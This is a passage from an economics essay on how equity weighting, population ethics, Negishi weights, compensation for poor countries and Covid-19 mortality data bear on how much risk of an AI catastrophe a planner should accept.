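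This ranking conflicts with the intuition, noted by Jones, that extinction is worse than the same chance of death for each person. Fleurbaey concedes that the ranking is less intuitive when a hazard kills everybody, but he attributes this to an "illusion" about catastrophes. He thinks people feel that a disaster for one generation endangers the next. His model already includes everyone who matters, including future generations, so that worry does not apply.

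He also cites in support a 1980 argument by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney that trying to avoid catastrophes tends to concentrate risk on a few people, contrary to the most basic idea of fairness in sharing risk. Suppose a dangerous job will certainly kill Ann if she does it alone, but if she and Bob split it, each runs an independent 50% risk of dying. Splitting the job is fairer, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both will die, so a planner determined to avoid a double death would send Ann alone.

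The planner could avoid this conflict by tossing a coin to decide who does the whole job, which would give Ann and Bob equal chances and rule out a double death. But it would also guarantee that one of them dies while the other lives, the outcome that Fleurbaey's planner likes least. In this case, the planner can't achieve equal chances, equal results and a limit on the death toll all at once.

Fleurbaey's explanation of the intuition is plausible for ordinary disasters, but extinction is the one case where the worry about later generations is plainly correct. His model has a fixed list of people, and extinction prevents some people from ever existing. If a planner used his rule for people now alive and then added the value of future generations, a 10% risk of extinction would reduce that future value by 10%. The certain death of a random tenth of people would reduce the present generation's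 score by 9% of its value more than the extinction risk would. If those deaths left the future otherwise unchanged, extinction would be the worse risk whenever the future was worth more than nine-tenths of the present generation. Anyone who expects humanity to last for centuries would probably value the future far more than that.

### The rules applied to the two-group example

In the earlier example, one rich person has a utility of 6 and four poor people have 3.70 each. AI either kills all five or multiplies consumption by ten for those who gain, which adds 2.30 to each gainer's utility. Today, the square roots of the five utilities add up to S = 10.14. If AI succeeds, the new sum S′ is 10.57 when only the rich person gains and 12.68 when everyone does.

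An ex post planner accepts a probability of extinction p as long as (1 − p) × S′ is at least S. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

1 − S/S′

An ex ante planner first multiplies each person's utility by (1 − p) and then takes the square root, so the condition is that √(1 − p) × S′ is at least S. The acceptable risk is

1 − (S/S′)²

Fleurbaey's planner squares the average square root, then multiplies by 1 − p to allow for the risk. The planner therefore compares (1 − p) × (S′/5)² with (S/5)², which gives the same condition as for the ex ante planner.

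The table also shows what happens when each person independently has probability p of dying. Those columns assume a large population with the same mix of rich and poor, so almost exactly a share p of each group dies.

| Rule | Shared fate, only the rich gain | Shared fate, everyone gains | Separate deaths, only the rich gain | Separate deaths, everyone gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10% | 36% | 10% | 36% |
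| Ex ante prioritarian | 8.0% | 36% | 8.0% | 36% |
| Ex post prioritarian | 4.1% | 20% | 4.1% | 20% |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 8.0% | 36% | 4.1% | 20% |

Fleurbaey's planner agrees with the ex ante planner about extinction and with the ex post planner about separate deaths. This planner would accept nearly twice as much risk of an AI catastrophe because it would kill everyone.

Priority for the worse off lowers the acceptable risk when only the rich person gains, as it did with Bostrom's life-extending treatments. When everyone gains, ex ante priority and Fleurbaey's rule barely change the acceptable risk (36.0% against 35.6% for the utilitarian sum). Who gains matters more than which rule is used, since sharing the gains multiplies the acceptable risk by more than four under every prioritarian rule, while switching from the ex ante to the ex post rule roughly halves it.

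Even the most cautious planner in the table accepts a 4.1% risk on behalf of poor people who gain nothing, so giving the worse off more weight does not give them a veto.

The ex ante rule and Fleurbaey's match exactly in this example because everyone has the same chance of dying, death takes everyone to zero, and φ is a power function, which lets the planner factor the survival probability out of the sum. If φ were ln(1 + u) instead, the figures for a gain to the rich person would differ only slightly, at 6.84% and 6.79%.

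The gap is larger when nobody knows who will benefit. Suppose a successful AI will multiply one poor person's consumption by ten, and each of the four has an equal chance of being that person. The ex ante planner accepts a 10.5% risk, while Fleurbaey's planner accepts 9.6%, the same as if everyone knew in advance who would benefit. As in Diamond's coin flip, the ex ante planner treats uncertainty about which poor country will prosper from AI as a kind of fairness, while Fleurbaey's planner considers only that most of the poor will miss out.

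The low ex post figures are less robust because they depend on scoring death as zero. The square root is extremely steep near zero, so an ex post planner who does this gives death a weight out of proportion to the utility lost. But people who die in a catastrophe have already lived part of their lives, and Fleurbaey's examples use lifetime well-being. If each person has already enjoyed as much well-being as they would have ahead of them without AI, the ex post figures rise from 4.1% to 7.0% and from 20% to 31%. The other two rules give 8.2% and 36%, almost unchanged. Much of the apparent disagreement about extinction therefore comes from ignoring the years people have already lived.

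### The dead

Fleurbaey raises a serious difficulty with his own rule. Suppose Bob has a utility of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can trade a guaranteed 2 for a coin flip between 4 and 0. Ann is indifferent and Bob is unaffected, but the score under Fleurbaey's rule falls from 2 to 1.71 because the flip leaves Ann either above Bob or below him. It seems odd that Bob's presence should count against Ann's gamble.

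In practice, only the dead face no risk at all. If the planner includes them, their well-being affects how much risk the living should take. In the original version of the two-group example, where death scores zero, adding ten past people per living person, each with a utility of 2, lowers the extinction risk that Fleurbaey's planner accepts from 36% to 21% when everyone gains, and from 8.0% to 4.4% when only the rich person does. The lower figures are close to the ex post ones. The planner accepts less risk because the catastrophe would now leave the living worse off than their ancestors, instead of making everyone equal.

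Fleurbaey proves that a planner must maximize a weighted sum of utilities if the planner never chooses an option that is certain to be regretted, and follows a group's shared interests whenever its members face an equal risk that affects nobody else. Maximizing such a sum rules out any aversion to inequality in utility. Fleurbaey calls this result "a quite serious challenge" to inequality aversion in general, not only to his own proposal.

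He replies that it isn't absurd to worry that our descendants might end up worse off than our ancestors, which is much like the concern behind sustainability. The planner could also leave out past generations, although the evaluation would then change as people died. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) offers another solution, a special multiplicative formula that leaves out the dead and can still express any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

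Comparing people with everyone else in the same scenario can also undo the case for a negative discount rate. In *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a world whose consumption will either grow or shrink forever. A utilitarian planner gives more weight to the shrinking world, where an extra dollar does more good. But people alive at a given date in that world are better off than everyone who comes after them, so a planner using Fleurbaey's rule may give them less priority than people at the same date in the growing world. If growth is fast enough and humanity lasts long enough, the part of the discount rate that reflects uncertain growth turns from negative to positive, so the rule can give the future less weight than utilitarianism does.

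### The unborn

To judge extinction properly, the planner needs a view on population ethics, or how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* extends Fleurbaey's rule by letting the score depend on population size as well as on the equally distributed equivalent. This can capture the intuition that extinction is especially bad, but only if the planner decides that a larger population is better.

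Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, a team that includes Fleurbaey and Zuber, use a simpler utilitarian formula:

welfare = N^β × average well-being

N is the number of people who ever live, and β (beta) measures how much the planner values having more people. The planner judges outcomes by total well-being when β = 1 and by average well-being when β = 0.

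The choice of β can greatly change how much AI risk the planner accepts. Suppose humanity would last for ten equally large generations without AI. A successful AI would double well-being for all ten, while a failure would end humanity after the present generation, whose lives would be as good as they would have been without AI. The planner accepts a risk of failure of up to 53% at β = 1 and up to 59% at β = 0.5. At β = 0, the planner cares only about average well-being, which is the same in a world that ends early as in one that continues without AI, and so accepts any risk short of certainty.

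In *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues used this formula to compare 250 climate policies, each with a different limit on total carbon emissions. They assumed a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and then let warming add to it. When warming adds no risk, a higher η favours looser limits, because it discounts benefits to richer future generations more heavily.

A tiny extra risk from warming changes this. When Méjean and colleagues added a risk of one in ten million a year for each degree above 1°C, with η at 2.5 and β at 0.5, the best limit fell from 4,600 billion tons of carbon dioxide to 2,800 billion. As long as the planner put enough value on the number of people, tight limits were best both when η was close to 1 and when it was above 3, so people with opposite views about inequality could support the same policy.

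Méjean and colleagues explain that strong inequality aversion makes a short-lived and relatively poor population look especially bad. The value of existence also grows quickly with η in their formula, which measures well-being from a fixed threshold of consumption. For someone consuming ten times that threshold, a year of life is worth 2.3 years of consumption at η = 1, 9 at η = 2 and nearly 50 at η = 3. Growiec and Prettner's planner was so cautious about AI for much the same reason. The agreement between opposite views may not hold under Jones's method, which fixes the value of an American's year of life whatever η is.

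In some results, population ethics matters more than inequality aversion. At η = 3 and the same tiny extra risk, moving from average to total well-being cuts the best limit from 5,000 billion tons to less than 1,600 billion. If warming adds 0.1% a year per degree to the risk, the strictest limit, 400 billion tons, is best for every combination of views. At 10% a year per degree, the planner loosens the limit again, because future generations are so unlikely to exist that present consumption matters more.

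Méjean and colleagues say that nobody has the data to estimate these extra risks, so the numbers illustrate how the ethical choices interact and are not a forecast. The model also assumes that everyone in a generation has the same consumption, so it can compare a poorer present with a richer future, but not rich and poor countries within a generation.

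## Regional climate models that rule out transfers between countries

In 1996 the economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published RICE, a climate model that separates rich regions from poor ones. In models of this kind, a planner who adds up everybody's utility will want to send huge sums from rich regions to poor ones, because a dollar does more good in poor regions, and these transfers overshadow climate policy. Nordhaus and Yang prevented this by giving rich regions' welfare enough extra weight that the planner had no reason to transfer money.

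A planner evaluating AI faces the same question about transfers, because the equity-weighted result for a project can depend on whether the people who gain from it pay the people who only bear its risk.

### How Negishi weights work

Economists call the scaling factors Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that one can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight has to be the inverse of their marginal utility:

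Negishi weight ∝ 1 / u′(c) = c^η

With logarithmic utility, a person's Negishi weight equals their consumption. In the two-group example, the rich person's welfare gets a weight of 1 and each poor person's gets 0.1. An extra dollar adds ten times as much to a poor person's utility, but the planner counts that utility at a tenth, so moving a dollar from rich to poor doesn't raise total weighted welfare. Negishi weights therefore cancel the difference that equity weights are meant to capture.

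Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes the usual procedure. The modeller runs the model with no trade or transfers between regions, calculates the inverse of each region's marginal utility in each period, and runs the model again with these values as fixed weights.

If the planner applies the weights to the five lives in the example, extinction destroys (1 × 6) + (4 × 0.1 × 3.70), or 7.48, the same total that the unweighted analysis gave in money. The totals match because adding up market dollars is equivalent to using a Negishi-weighted sum of utilities, as Bressler and Heal (2022) show in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*. So an "unweighted" analysis contains weights, and in this example they value a poor person's well-being at a tenth of a rich person's.

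The weights greatly affect how a planner values big gambles. Suppose AI multiplies some people's consumption by ten, and the planner bases the Negishi weights on today's consumption.

| Whose consumption rises tenfold | Acceptable risk, everyone's welfare counted equally | Acceptable risk, Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rich person's | 10% | 24% |
| Only the poor people's | 31% | 11% |
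| Everyone's | 36% | 30% |

A planner who counts everyone equally would take three times as much risk to enrich the four poor people as to enrich the rich person. A planner using Negishi weights would take about twice as much risk to enrich the rich person as to enrich the four poor people.

### The modellers' defence

Modellers adopted these weights so that they could study climate policy without also solving world poverty, not because they believed rich people matter more. One group, quoted by Stanton, wrote that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Large transfers also seemed politically unrealistic, and the weights produced a single carbon price for the whole world, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

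Nordhaus has also argued that the calculation only simulates what markets would do. If the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the "maximization" is just an algorithm with no ethical force, according to a passage quoted in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2025). This position is consistent, but it means the calculation can't establish what governments should do. A similar simulation of AI might help predict how much risk companies will run, but it couldn't be used to decide how much risk is acceptable.

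Stanton's main objection is that the modellers use diminishing marginal utility to discount the future but ignore it when they compare rich and poor regions today. Stanton also doubts that political realism justifies the weights, because rich countries already give some aid and the emissions cuts recommended in the same models go beyond what current technology allows.

A more technical flaw comes from recalculating the weights in every period. Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2021), in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, show that this secretly changes how much each region cares about its own future. The planner acts as if a region's pure rate of time preference had increased by about

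η × (average growth rate − region's growth rate)

Nordhaus and Yang restricted capital flows between regions, so their model gave different carbon prices in different regions. They therefore adjusted the weights until the prices matched. Anthoff and colleagues argue that the prices should have been left to differ. They calculate that if India's economy keeps growing faster than America's and the two carbon prices are to meet in 2070, India's price today should be less than half of America's.

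India has grown about 3 percentage points a year faster than the United States since 1980. With η at 1.5, the formula makes the planner discount American well-being 4.5 percentage points a year faster than Indian well-being, so in this case the error favours the poorer country.

AI could reverse that. If poor countries automated ten years later than rich ones, as in Coefficient Giving's model, a tenfold difference in income would become fiftyfold. With η at 1, the weight on a poor person's welfare would fall from a tenth of a rich person's to a fiftieth, and the planner would value poor people's survival less because their incomes had fallen behind.

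### Equal weights without transfers

A modeller who thinks large transfers are impossible can rule them out and still count everyone's welfare equally. Lang does this with RICE. If the carbon price must be the same everywhere, it is about 15% higher in 2025 than with Negishi weights. If prices can differ, the planner sets them higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and total emissions fall by 21%.

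The 15% is far smaller than the nearly eightfold increase Prest and colleagues found in the social cost of carbon. One reason is that a worldwide carbon price also costs poor countries money, and Lang's planner gives extra weight to those costs as well as to the damage from warming.

Lang also proves that counting everyone equally raises the uniform carbon price only if poorer countries prefer a higher price than richer ones do. In the simulations they do, mainly because of Africa, which has the highest damages and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred price is more than twice America's.

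The small AI project in the two-group example follows the same pattern. At the break-even share, where the poor receive about 20% of the gain, rich and poor people who considered only their own gains and lives would all accept a risk of up to 0.134%. If the poor receive less, they want a lower limit than the rich do, and equity weights move the planner's limit toward theirs.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

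Many economists think project appraisal is the wrong way to help the poor. In *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Harberger (2008) considers a project that costs one group $1,000 and gives a poorer group $500. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the cost counts as $500 and the benefit as $750, so the project passes despite wasting $500. The government could instead give the poor $500 directly. Even if a third of the money it raised went to administration and other costs, it would need to collect only $750.

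The waste can get worse as the weights differ more. With the weights in the two-group example, a project could cost a rich person almost $10 for every $1 it gave a poor person and still pass the cost-benefit test.

*On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy* (Kaplow 2004) turns this into a general method. The analyst imagines the government adopting a policy together with a change in income tax that cancels the policy's effects on distribution. In basic cases, changes in people's incentives to work also cancel, so the analyst only has to ask whether the policy is efficient.

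Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, points out that a redistributive regulation whose benefits shrink as people earn more discourages work, much as an income tax does. The 2023 US guidance counted the benefits of such redistribution but ignored this cost. The problem may be smaller for payments between countries. Hemel notes that this cost doesn't arise when a benefit depends on something people can't change by earning more, such as their height. A flat payment to everyone in Malawi wouldn't depend on earnings either, although taxing AI profits to fund it could still discourage investment.

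Posner and Weisbach apply the tax argument to climate treaties. In their view, rich countries that want to help poor ones should do it directly, not through the design of climate policy. They also think a treaty has to leave every country better off by its own standards, or some won't sign.

The obvious reply is that there is no world tax system. Bressler and Heal observe that Americans benefit from burning fossil fuels, while nobody compensates people in Niger for the resulting deaths. Another common defence of unweighted analysis is that different people win and lose from each project, so everyone eventually comes out ahead. That is hard to believe of countries that keep missing out on new technology, and it fails for extinction because there would be no later projects to make up for the loss.

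Even within one country, it is doubtful that governments can rely on taxes alone to reduce inequality. The LPE Project's *Equity in Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that the public wants more equality but doesn't want to get it only through taxation. It recommends redistributing modestly across many policy areas, wherever this is cheap.

The tax argument also addresses a different problem. Harberger worries about weights that approve wasteful projects because they help the poor, but in the AI case the weights may reject a profitable project because it endangers the poor and gives them nothing. Anyone who prefers direct transfers should then want the project to go ahead with a transfer that compensates the poor, and the argument gives no reason to approve the project without one.

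### Four ways for a government to count foreigners

Without a world government, each country has to decide how much weight to give harm to foreigners. Anthoff and Tol describe four principles. Under sovereignty, a government ignores effects abroad. Under altruism, it cares about foreigners' welfare in general. A government that acts as a good neighbour feels guilty about the harm it causes abroad, and judges this harm as the victims would. Under compensation, or liability, the government pays for the damage.

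The table applies these principles to the rich person's government when the rich person receives the whole gain of 0.01. It assumes that the altruist counts foreigners' welfare half as much as its own citizen's and the good neighbour counts it fully.

| Principle | Loss if everyone dies | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 6 | 0.167% |
| Compensation | 7.48 | 0.134% |
| Altruism | 13.39 | 0.075% |
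| Good neighbour | 20.79 | 0.048% |

The highest limit is only three and a half times the lowest, whereas Anthoff and Tol found that carbon taxes differed by up to a factor of 70. The range is narrower partly because extinction also kills the government's own citizens, so even a selfish government has reason to be careful.

The example also treats the rich world as one country, which understates the danger of selfish decisions. If the rich world consisted of ten equal countries and one of them took the whole gain, that country's government would accept a risk of about 1.6% under sovereignty, more than thirty times the good neighbour's limit.

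Governments' behaviour suggests that they care less about inequality abroad than at home. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, collected 435 estimates of η from 24 studies of the choices that people and governments make. National tax systems mostly implied values between 1 and 2, while foreign aid usually implied values below 1. This difference may describe politics accurately without being justified. Del Campo and colleagues warn that existing policies can be bad, and that analysts who adopt the values implied by those policies will perpetuate them.

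### Paying the poor to bear the risk

Suppose the project carries a 0.05% risk of killing everyone. The rich person gains 0.01, or $400 a year. In unweighted money, the risk costs all five people a total of 0.0037, so the project passes easily. In the weighted analysis, the expected loss is 20.79 × 0.0005, or 0.0104, slightly more than the gain, so the project fails.

The project only narrowly fails the weighted test. If the money values of the lives stay the same, it passes at any η below about 0.98, so a planner who took η from foreign aid budgets would probably go ahead.

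A small payment changes the weighted result without changing η. Each poor person values a year of life at 0.37, so a 0.05% risk of losing it costs them 0.37 × 0.0005, or $7.39 a year. The total for all four is about $30, which is 7.4% of the rich person's gain. The rich person's own risk is worth $120.

| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rich person's net gain, in money | $280 | $250 |
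| Each poor person's net gain, in money | −$7.39 | $0 |
| Weighted total, in the rich person's dollars | −$16 | $250 |

With the payment, the poor are no worse off by their own valuation, the rich person is much better off, and the project comfortably passes the weighted test. The unweighted total is $250 in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at it couldn't tell whether the payment had been made.

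The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen, whom Stanton quotes, called compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners compensate the losers, one can judge the actual outcome without a test. If they don't, it isn't clear why the losers should care that the winners could have paid. In the example, the unweighted test is correct about the compensated project but misleading about the uncompensated one.

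Passing the weighted test doesn't show that the poor have been fully compensated, however. Because each dollar counts ten times as much when it goes to them, a total payment of $1.76 a year, or 44 cents each, is enough to pass the test. The poor would still be losing almost $7 each. Anyone who wants the poor to be no worse off has to check that directly.

Transfers between countries might lose a lot of money on the way, but even if nearly nine-tenths of the payment disappeared before it reached the poor, the rich person in this project could compensate them fully and still be better off. Compensation gets harder as the risk rises, and at a risk of 0.134% it uses up everything the rich person has left after allowing for their own risk.

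### Promises to share AI's gains

If the example were scaled up to a world economy of $110 trillion a year, the gain would be about $790 billion a year and the payment about $58 billion a year. Existing proposals for sharing AI's gains are either much smaller or depend on events that may never happen.

The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A company would sign a legal contract to give away part of its profits if AI ever raised them to a substantial fraction of world output. No leading AI company was publicly known to have signed one by the end of 2025. The clause's timing also makes it unsuitable as compensation, because people bear the risk when a company builds and runs a dangerous system, but the company pays only if it later makes a fortune.

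OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and any excess was to go to the nonprofit that controlled it. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap, which shows that a company can change its own promise. It also gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Both the stake and the commitment are substantial, but poor countries have no legal claim to either.

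Governments have mostly discussed voluntary funds. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI that would help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. The following year the secretary-general suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. No country would have to contribute, and even $3 billion is only about a twentieth of one year's payment in the scaled-up example.

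Shared computing power could still be worth more than its price if it helped poor countries adopt AI sooner. But it mainly benefits people who have the electricity, skills and businesses to use it. A farmer who never uses the computers would bear the same risk as before. Giving cash is less ambitious but better suited to compensation, because everyone who faces the risk can receive it.

By the end of 2025, none of these arrangements had given poor countries an enforceable right to payment. Bressler and Heal recount that in 1996 the economist Kenneth Arrow and his colleagues proposed that analysts should ask whether compensation is likely, not just whether it is possible. By that standard, an analyst should treat the AI project as uncompensated, and at a 0.05% risk it fails the weighted test.

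### Payment without consent

Suppose the rich person sends each poor person $7.39 a year without asking whether they agree. The amount is only an analyst's guess at what they would accept. If the poor people value a year of life at six years of consumption, as the rich person does, they need $12 each, and $7.39 leaves them worse off.

The sum is also small because they are poor. The rich person would want $120 to bear the same risk. If the price is set by what people would accept, the poorest people are the cheapest to endanger. Governments made much the same complaint about the 1995 climate report. Some dangers from AI could be aimed at poor countries alone, though extinction risk can't be.

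In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered a general version of this problem: why not let people violate others' rights whenever they pay full compensation? One of his answers was that compensation that only covers the losses gives the whole benefit of the exchange to the person who imposes it. In the example, the rich person keeps a net gain of $250 and the poor get nothing beyond their losses. If all five had to agree and split the net gain equally, each poor person would receive about $57 a year. The payment would then be 57% of the gain instead of 7%.

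Consent therefore matters in principle and also affects the price, because a country that can't refuse has no power to bargain and must accept what it is given.

Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, though. Some people would refuse any sum, and a single refusal would block a project that billions of others wanted, even one that might save their lives. Häggström's proposal to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is more workable, but it would let that majority impose the risk on everyone else. Governments could negotiate for their citizens, as they do in other treaties, but some would keep the money. Children also can't consent, and there is no way to pay people who haven't been born yet.

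Actually paying the poor answers the objection that they bear a risk for nothing, but not the objection that somebody else decided to risk their lives. A treaty that poor countries were free to reject would partly answer both objections, and it would probably cost rich countries much more than 7%.

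## Covid-19 as a model for AI catastrophes that people survive unequally

Extinction would kill everyone, so an analyst studying it has to consider who gains from AI but not who suffers. An AI-assisted pandemic, or a failure of power and payment systems that lasted for months, would leave most people alive but some much worse off than others. In the two-group example, the acceptable risk of a catastrophe with the same dollar loss ranges from 0.36% to 31%, depending on who suffers and who gains.

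*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if it ends humanity or permanently holds it back. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 11% for inequality and unemployment, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. The survey didn't estimate the chance that at least one such catastrophe would happen, and adding the separate figures wouldn't give it, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

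### What Covid-19 did in rich and poor countries

Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of the world's population, so it is a small-scale model for an AI catastrophe, but its death toll is unusually well measured. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts the total for 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, with a 95% uncertainty range of 20.6 to 23.6 million. Countries officially reported only 7.0 million Covid deaths. The larger figure also includes people who died because health care and the economy were disrupted, so it is more useful for thinking about a long power failure, in which many deaths would be indirect.

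The table compares the new estimate with WHO's 2022 estimate. The breakdown of the 2022 estimate comes from PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. The vaccine figures come from WHO's 2021 report, as described by Bagcchi (2021), except for the high-income share, which is what remains after subtracting the other shares.

| Country income group | Share of excess deaths, 2020–23 | Earlier estimate, 2020–21 | Share of vaccine doses, early in the rollout |
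|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 15% | 47% |
| Upper-middle | 35% | 28% | 33% |
| Lower-middle | 37% | 53% | 19% |
| Low | 4% | 4% | 1% |

The two estimates of deaths cover different years and use different methods, so the changes between them don't show a trend, but they do show how uncertain the division of deaths between countries is. UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for the earlier total. According to Health Policy Watch's *Global deaths during COVID are triple official numbers*, WHO's experts put India's toll at almost ten times the 481,000 deaths its government had reported, which is nearly a third of the world total.

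The 4% for low-income countries is the least reliable figure. More than 90% of high-income countries had usable death records throughout the pandemic, but no low-income country had records covering even half of its deaths, so WHO had to fill the gaps with models.

The comparison also depends on age. In 2020, high-income countries had the highest excess death rate. In 2021, their rate was around 150 per 100,000, about the same as in lower-middle-income countries. But rich countries have older populations, and 65% of the excess deaths were among people aged 65 or over. When WHO adjusted for age, the rates rose considerably in the two poorer income groups and fell in the two richer ones. WHO suggests that poorer countries' health systems had less capacity and that their public health measures came later.

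The unadjusted rates are right for counting Covid's victims, but the age-adjusted rates may matter more for AI risk, because a future pandemic might not spare the young. Poorer countries would then lose the protection their young populations gave them against Covid.

Regulators authorized effective vaccines in December 2020, and supply was large enough for every country's needs by late 2021, according to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*. That delay of about a year is much shorter than the ten years in Coefficient Giving's model of income, but it fell in the year excess deaths peaked, at 10.4 million. Vaccines wouldn't have prevented all of those deaths, but a defence against a fast-moving disaster is much less valuable if it arrives after the peak.

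The economic losses were also unequal. Jones notes that the United States and many other economies lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid the virus. For poorer countries, the number of people who fell into poverty is a more telling measure. In *Death and Destitution*, Ferreira, Sterck and colleagues (2021) estimated that by December 2020 Covid had caused the loss of almost 20 million years of life and added more than 120 million years spent in poverty. The burden of deaths rose sharply with national income per head, while the burden of poverty fell.

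Ferreira and colleagues concluded that poverty reduced well-being more than early death did in most poor and middle-income countries. By their world totals, poverty is the larger loss if a year of it is at least about a sixth as bad as losing a year of life. Decerf and Sterck's later survey in seven countries put that ratio at 71% on average, though with different poverty lines. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison stops before the deadliest year, so it probably understates how much of the final toll came from deaths, especially in lower-middle-income countries.

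### Weighting a loss that people survive

Suppose a catastrophe kills nobody but reduces total consumption in the two-group example by $1,600 a year, or 0.04. If the rich person bears the whole loss, their consumption falls by 4% and their utility by 0.04. If the four poor people share it, each loses 10% of their consumption, and their total utility falls by 0.42. Multiplying the 0.04 loss by the equity weight of 10 gives 0.40, a close enough approximation of that fall.

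The weight becomes less accurate as the loss grows.

| Total loss | Each poor person's loss | Utility lost if the rich person bears it | Utility lost if the poor bear it | Poor people's loss estimated with a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 0.11 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.22 | 2.77 | 2.00 |
| 0.36 | 90% | 0.45 | 9.21 | 3.60 |

As a poor person loses half their consumption, each dollar lost hurts more than the one before, and their weight rises from 10 to 20. Multiplying the whole loss of 0.20 by the starting weight gives 2.00, which is too low, and multiplying it by the final weight gives 4.00, which is too high. As with large gains, the analyst has to compare people's utilities directly. The error from using the starting weight is larger at η = 2, where halving someone's consumption reduces their utility by twice as much as that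 weight implies.

Today's weights overstate the value of large gains to poor people and understate the harm of large losses. An analyst who used them for both the gains and the losses in a decision about AI would therefore accept too much risk on poor people's behalf.

In the last row, each poor person is left with $400 a year. Many people couldn't survive on that, so a large enough economic loss would also cause deaths.

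### Losses inside a country

Averaging hides losses as well as gains. In the earlier case, two of the four poor people consume 0.05 each and the other two consume 0.15 each. If all four live in one country, a total loss of 0.04 is still 10% of the country's consumption. Total utility falls by 0.29 if the two better-off people split the loss equally, and by 1.02 if the two poorest do. An analyst who knew only the averages would report a fall of 0.42 in both cases.

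Climate models often use even larger groups. According to Anthoff and Emmerling, a typical model divides the world into 10 to 16 regions and assumes that everyone in a region consumes the same amount. They point out that this accounts for inequality between regions but not between the countries inside them. They think ignoring inequality within countries is easier to justify, because national governments have ways to redistribute income and regions usually don't.

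That argument is less convincing after a catastrophe. A government can't easily send money to the people who need it most if the payment system has failed, and a country that relied on foreign aid may find its donors in trouble too.

Averages hide differences by age and sex as well as by income. In 2021, the excess death rate among people aged 85 or over was more than ten times the rate among people in their late fifties, and men made up 57% of all excess deaths over the four years. An AI catastrophe could have a very different pattern. A long power failure, for instance, would be especially dangerous for people who depend on medical equipment, whatever their country's average income.

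### Adding the deaths

To compare deaths with economic losses, Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert each death into a fall in one person's consumption that would be equally bad. The share of consumption left after the fall is

[1 + s(η − 1)]^(−1/(η − 1))

where s is the VSL divided by lifetime consumption. With s = 7 and η = 2, the share is one-eighth, so a death is as bad as permanently losing 87.5% of one's consumption. This is the same formula that gives the zero line in Jones's utility function, where s is 6.

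On these assumptions, killing 5% of the population at random is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%. For comparison, the 1918 flu killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States. Killing 10% of people is more than six times as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 10%, because the cut removes only the least valuable part of what each person consumes. This multiple is smaller in larger disasters, because each further cut in consumption does more harm than the last, while every death counts the same.

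Martin and Pindyck assume that everyone has the same consumption before the catastrophe. They warn that their method would cause problems in comparisons between countries, because it makes the loss from a death depend on the victim's wealth. In the two-group example, if s is 7 for everybody and η is 2, the utility loss from a poor person's death is ten times the loss from a rich person's. With logarithmic utility, the two losses are equal, so the ranking depends on these assumptions.

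How long the economic damage lasts also matters. Suppose a catastrophe gives each poor person a 1% chance of dying with 40 years left to live, and cuts the survivors' consumption by 10%. With Jones's logarithmic function and no discounting, the economic loss outweighs the deaths only if it lasts about 14 years or more. If the victims are old, with ten years left, three and a half years is enough. Martin and Pindyck treat falls in consumption as permanent, although they cite evidence that economies on average regain about half of the output they lose.

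Death and poverty also make each other worse. In Martin and Pindyck's lower-risk case, with η at 3, people would permanently give up about 10% of their consumption to eliminate pandemic risk. About 40% of that willingness comes from the separate risk of economic slumps, because people who might become poorer have more reason to protect the consumption they have left. By the same logic, pandemic protection should be worth a larger share of income in countries with frequent economic crises, though the model doesn't compare countries.

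These estimates may be too high when many people die. VSL measures what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and applying it to every American gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay. But even when they reduce s to 2 or 3, they find that people would give up 4% to 9% of their consumption to avoid pandemics.

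### Which countries would suffer most

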